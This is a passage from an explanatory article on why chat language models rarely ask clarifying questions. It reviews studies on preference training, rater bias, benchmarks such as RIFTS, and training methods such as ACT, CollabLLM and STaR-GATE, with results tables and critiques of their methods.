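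Researchers call this stage preference training. One popular method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), tries to increase the following margin for each pair of replies:

margin = change in log P(preferred reply) − change in log P(rejected reply)

P is the probability that the model writes the reply, and the change is relative to the model before this training stage. The formula does not depend on what happens after the reply, so training encourages a question only if raters prefer the question on its own.

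### What the rater can't see

In the earlier example, where 70% of users want answer A and 30% want answer B, giving A immediately has an average value of 0.7. Asking first has a value of 0.9 if we subtract 0.1 for the inconvenience to the user. A rater who sees only the question might give it 0.5 for being polite and relevant, so training would favour answering with A, whereas a rater who sees the whole conversation would give it 0.9, so training would favour asking. Rating whole conversations doesn't have to produce a model that always asks, because if 95% of users want A, answering immediately has a higher value (0.95) than asking first (0.9).

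But showing raters the next turn may not be enough. In the 70-to-30 case, raters who want A slightly prefer the direct answer because it gives them A sooner, while raters who want B strongly prefer the question. If each rater only picks a winner, the direct answer still wins by 70% to 30%, because the comparison doesn't record how strong each preference is. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting how many users end up with the answer they wanted, which is 100% with the question and 70% with the direct answer. They choose the direct answer when the two are tied, which discourages unnecessary questions.

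### Whether raters prefer answers

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked for a bias against questions in UltraFeedback, a public dataset for preference training. Questions appeared in 13.77% of preferred replies and 18.35% of rejected ones. This fits the argument that chat training favours answering, but the gap is small, and the count includes every kind of question, even a closing "Does that help?" The rejected replies may also have been worse for other reasons. UltraFeedback's preferences are synthetic, so they are only indirect evidence of what people prefer.

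*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives a programming example that shows the bias more directly. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately, but the code also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other reply asks about the user's requirements. A language model judging helpfulness rated the code higher. Both replies scored zero on a test of whether the code worked, because the first reply's code was wrong and the second reply contained none. When the researchers continued both conversations with a simulated user, the question scored much higher because it led to code that passed every test. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate their method, so it shows that the bias can occur but not how often.

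### Whether preference training reduces asking

To compare models with people, Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections in which one person supports, teaches or persuades another. GPT-3.5 wrote its own version of each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, given the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then labelled the messages. A clarification checks what the other person meant, while a follow-up asks them for more information. The table shows how often each occurred.

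| Conversation | Clarification, people | Clarification, GPT-3.5 | Follow-up, people | Follow-up, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.1% | 0% | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Language teaching | 3.8% | 0.6% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Persuasion | 0.3% | 0% | 8.2% | 1.7% |

People rarely asked for clarification, but GPT-3.5 almost never did. GPT-3.5 also asked fewer follow-up questions than people did, though the gap depended on the setting and was negligible in teaching. The paper gives the average gap as 64.3%, but the figures in its table work out at about half.

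To find out which stage of training was responsible, the researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first on example conversations and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. They saved ten versions during each stage and measured how well each agreed with people about when to ask. Agreement showed no trend during the first stage and fell during DPO. Its correlation with the amount of DPO training was −0.78 for clarifications and −0.70 for follow-ups. In a separate set of Llama 7B models trained on preferences from real people, agreement was about 40% lower after preference training.

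These results concern the timing of questions more than their number. After DPO, Mistral's clarification rate in emotional support rose from 0.47% to 0.93%, while its follow-up rate fell from 20% to 16%. Both changes are within the margins of error. Before it saw any preference data, the model already asked for clarification far less often than people, whose rate was 3.1%. The example conversations may partly explain this, since the assistant asked a question in only 11.83% of them. The researchers also started DPO from the version that had agreed best with people. Some of its lead may have been luck, which would exaggerate the later decline in agreement. Preference training probably makes a model worse at judging when to ask, but this experiment doesn't show that it is the main reason models ask so little.

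### Questions in real chat logs

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied logs of real conversations from WildChat and Bing Chat. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and their users did so in 6%, which the paper's summary describes as language models being three times less likely than humans to ask. In MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which people play the assistant, the human assistants also asked in 2% of their turns, so on this measure the chatbots asked as often as people in the same role.

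Other measures do differ between chatbots and human assistants. Chatbot users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did, while users in MultiWOZ, where the assistants were human, asked 1.7 times as many as the assistants. Chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. A long answer can replace a clarifying question by covering several things the user might have meant, but the user then has to find the relevant part. Users corrected or restated their requests in about 23% of their turns with chatbots and 7% with human assistants. The collections contain different tasks, so the type of assistant may not fully explain these differences.

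The same study introduces RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. A model trained on the logs predicted how each user would continue. If it predicted that the user would correct, clarify or build on the reply, the message was labelled as needing a question first. Seven models, the newest being o3-mini, averaged 23% accuracy. They were right about 96% of the messages labelled as needing no question and 2% of those labelled as needing one. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labelled as needing clarification, although many people who ask it would be satisfied with a list of causes.

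Llama 3.1 8B's score rose to 54% when a second model checked each message and added an instruction to ask if it predicted trouble. Llama could therefore ask when told to, but had difficulty deciding when to ask. The size of the gain is less reliable, because the researchers built the benchmark from messages that the same kind of prediction model had classified correctly and with the most confidence.

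### Other explanations

Developers may want their models to answer without asking questions first, which is often reasonable when the reply is short. They can put this preference in the instructions for raters or in a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a product adds to each conversation. Shaikh and colleagues had no access to Bing Chat's system prompt, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of training. System prompts can't be the whole explanation, because open models also rarely asked questions in RIFTS. Instructions to raters are harder to rule out, because raters told to penalise unnecessary questions would make much the same choices as raters who can't see what a question is for.

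The habit may also begin before either kind of training. The RIFTS paper cites evidence that models tend to follow instructions even before they are trained to, probably because the web contains so many how-to articles, which answer a request without first asking the reader anything.

Weak belief updating is a separate problem that better ratings wouldn't fix. If a model asks a question and then ignores the user's reply, a rater who sees the whole conversation should prefer a direct answer. In the *PrefDisco* tests, asking questions made the response worse in 29% of cases, so ratings based on outcomes could teach some models to ask even less. Retraining helps researchers separate these causes, because they can change the ratings, the examples or how the model uses replies, and see which change improves the result.

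### Rating questions by what happens next

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the missing turn on three small models. They used factual questions from Google searches, with answers from several people. Each distinct answer represents a user who meant the question in a particular way, such as one who uses "football" to mean soccer rather than American football.

The researchers first taught each model to ask clarifying questions by showing it examples. The model then wrote six candidate questions for each search, and the researchers ranked them in two ways. The standard ranking came from a reward model, a program trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies to predict ratings. For the other ranking, a simulated user answered each question, a model wrote a final answer, and the question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The researchers then applied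 DPO with each ranking. The table shows F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well the final answers match the ones users wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, trained on examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, standard ratings added | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, outcome ratings added | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

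Outcome ratings beat standard ones by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Standard ratings hardly helped two of the models, which supports the claim that raters can't recognise a useful question when they see only the question. However, every candidate in this comparison was a question, so the result concerns what to ask and doesn't show that raters prefer answers to questions.

The simulated users may also have made clarifying questions look more useful than they are. Each had access to the intended answer, and although the researchers discarded replies that stated it outright, the remaining replies could still contain hints. Clarification shouldn't help much when the user's question has only one meaning, yet Llama 2 scored 38.3 on such questions after asking for clarification and 25.4 when it answered directly. Hints would raise the scores of all the models that ask, so they affect the comparison with direct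 answers more than the comparison between the two kinds of rating.

Another experiment let the models choose between asking and answering. With outcome ratings, Llama 2 asked 56% of the time, and its F1 rose from 21.3 to 24.3. Its choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, hardly better than the 52.1% expected from asking at random just as often. It was better at recognising when its direct answer would be right, scoring 61.9% compared with 55.4% for random choice. Outcome ratings therefore improved the choice of question much more clearly than the decision to ask.

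### Training a model when to ask

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents ACT, a training method that focuses on the decision to ask. It starts with conversations in which the correct next step, asking or answering, is already known. For each one, Gemini writes a reply that takes the wrong step, as the rejected half of a pair. The model being trained also writes a reply. If it takes the wrong step, that reply becomes the rejected example. If it takes the right one, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model answers, and the whole exchange becomes the preferred example only if the final answer is good enough.

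The researchers trained Zephyr 7B, a small chat model, and tested it on questions about financial tables and text. The table shows how well it chose between asking and answering, measured by an F1 score that weights the two choices equally.

| Training examples | Imitating correct replies | Ordinary DPO | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.0 | 59.4 | 82.2 |
| 100 | 82.3 | 61.3 | 86.0 |
| 250 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 89.6 |

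ACT did much better than ordinary DPO with 50 examples, but only slightly better with 250. Ordinary DPO compares fixed pairs of replies and doesn't use later turns. So comparing single replies can teach a model when to ask, as long as the preferred reply is a question whenever the model should ask one. The problem in ordinary chat training may lie more in which replies raters prefer than in comparing single replies.

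ACT also improved the answers that followed a question. With 50 examples, those answers scored 57.2, compared with 43.5 for imitation and 35.6 for ordinary DPO. The test involved no real users, and the missing information was factual. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose between asking and answering about as well with ten examples in its prompt, scoring 81.4 to 85.7 depending on the prompt. Retraining may matter less for a more capable model.

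CollabLLM, which Wu and colleagues built from Llama 3.1 8B, learns from conversations about documents, programming and mathematics. To score a reply, the software continues the conversation for a few turns with GPT-4o-mini as the user, then calculates:

reward = task success − penalty for length + judge's rating of the interaction

It averages this reward over several possible continuations, so a question earns credit for the better work it leads to. In the document task, rewards based on these continuations gave better results than rewards for the immediate reply, even when both had the same three parts.

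The researchers also tested the version of CollabLLM trained on programming by giving it questions about a passage of text. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original Llama. But it also asked unnecessarily on 27.7% of the clear ones, almost three times Llama's 9.6%. The gap between the rates for ambiguous and clear questions grew from 6.7 to 25.2 percentage points, so CollabLLM had learned to tell the two kinds apart better as well as asking more often.

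### Training a model what to ask

*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method from Google that uses no ratings. It starts with complete profiles of people's tastes in films. One example profile lists favourite genres, themes, humour and directors, and a limited interest in animated musicals. Gemini 2.0 orders each profile's details from general to specific and writes a question that would reveal each one. The software then deletes the details one at a time, most specific first, until the profile is empty.

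Each deletion creates a training example, in which the input is what remains of the profile and the target is the question that would recover the deleted detail. In the second stage, Gemma 7B learns to produce these questions, and so to rebuild the profile from nothing. In tests with up to ten questions, the ROUGE score, which measures the overlap in wording between the rebuilt and true profiles, rose from 0.40 to 0.68.

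Small models can therefore learn to ask better questions from good examples alone, which suggests that a lack of such examples is part of the problem. The method doesn't teach a model when to ask, because the test continues until the questions run out or the profile is complete. The test also used only simulated users and didn't measure whether better profiles lead to better film recommendations. The trained model tends to ask about genre and era first and about atmosphere or special effects last, so a good standard order that changes little from person to person could account for much of the improvement.

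Still, the method gives the model a target for every question, not only a single reward at the end. Bose and colleagues blame that single reward for the fixed question sequence in the CAPE study.

### STaR-GATE and the use of replies

STaR-GATE, from Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trains a model both to ask about preferences and to use the replies. The researchers combined everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, with invented personas to make 25,500 pairs. They used 25,000 for training and 500 for testing. One round of training works as follows:

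1. GPT-4 reads a persona and a request and writes an ideal response for that person.
2. Mistral 7B, which sees only the request, holds ten conversations of up to three turns with a larger model that plays the persona.
3. For each conversation, the software calculates how likely the original Mistral would be to write the ideal response after it. This is the reward.
4. The software keeps the conversation with the highest reward and discards the other nine.
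5. The current version of Mistral writes its own response, using the conversation that was kept.
6. The original Mistral learns to produce the questions from that conversation and the response that followed them.

The reward is higher for questions whose replies make the ideal response more probable. Suppose the ideal recipe contains the word "lentils". If the model learns that the user is vegetarian, it might give that word a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.02. That change adds ln(0.2) − ln(0.02), or about 2.3, to the log probability of the response. A question about the user's favourite colour would add almost nothing.

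After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's responses to the original model's in 72% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement. The win rate fell to 65% and 62% when other models played the user. Every test conversation contained questions, so the study shows nothing about when to ask.

To find out how much of the gain came from the questions, the researchers gave the retrained model's conversations to the original Mistral and had it write the responses. Its win rate was 57% after two rounds and fell to 50% after a third. Better questions alone therefore produced about a third of the gain over chance after two rounds, and the rest depended on the model having also learned to use the replies. This strongly supports weak updating as a separate cause, at least in a small model.

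The kind of text the model was trained to write also mattered. When it trained only on questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking. When it trained on GPT-4's ideal responses, it began to make up facts about users, because those responses contained details that no one had mentioned in the conversation, and its win rate ended at 50%. This matches the flight study of Qiu and colleagues, where models also learned more from responses that fitted the evidence than from perfect ones.

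### Retrained models with real people

Only two of these projects tested their models with real users. In the earlier one, Hong and colleagues had a large language model invent personas and write conversations in which an assistant succeeded or failed at a task such as finding out what a traveller would enjoy. The model then revised the conversations so that the imaginary person didn't reveal everything at the start. They used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model on the revised conversations. This method passes the final reward back to earlier turns, so a question earns credit if conversations that contain it tend to end well. In a user study, the trained models did better than far larger models that had only been prompted. Because the training covers the whole conversation, it's hard to tell whether the improvement came from better questions, better timing or better use of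 the replies.

Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with CollabLLM, the original Llama, or Llama prompted to ask questions. Compared with the original Llama, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. People took longest with the prompted version, and one participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". One user said CollabLLM also asked for information they had already given, a milder form of the same fault.

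These results are more encouraging than those of Suh and colleagues, whose assistant did no better with real people after training with a prompted role-player. Neither study tested how well the assistant learned a person's preferences. When Bose and colleagues measured that with simulated users, CollabLLM scored lower than the prompted Llama in three of four areas.
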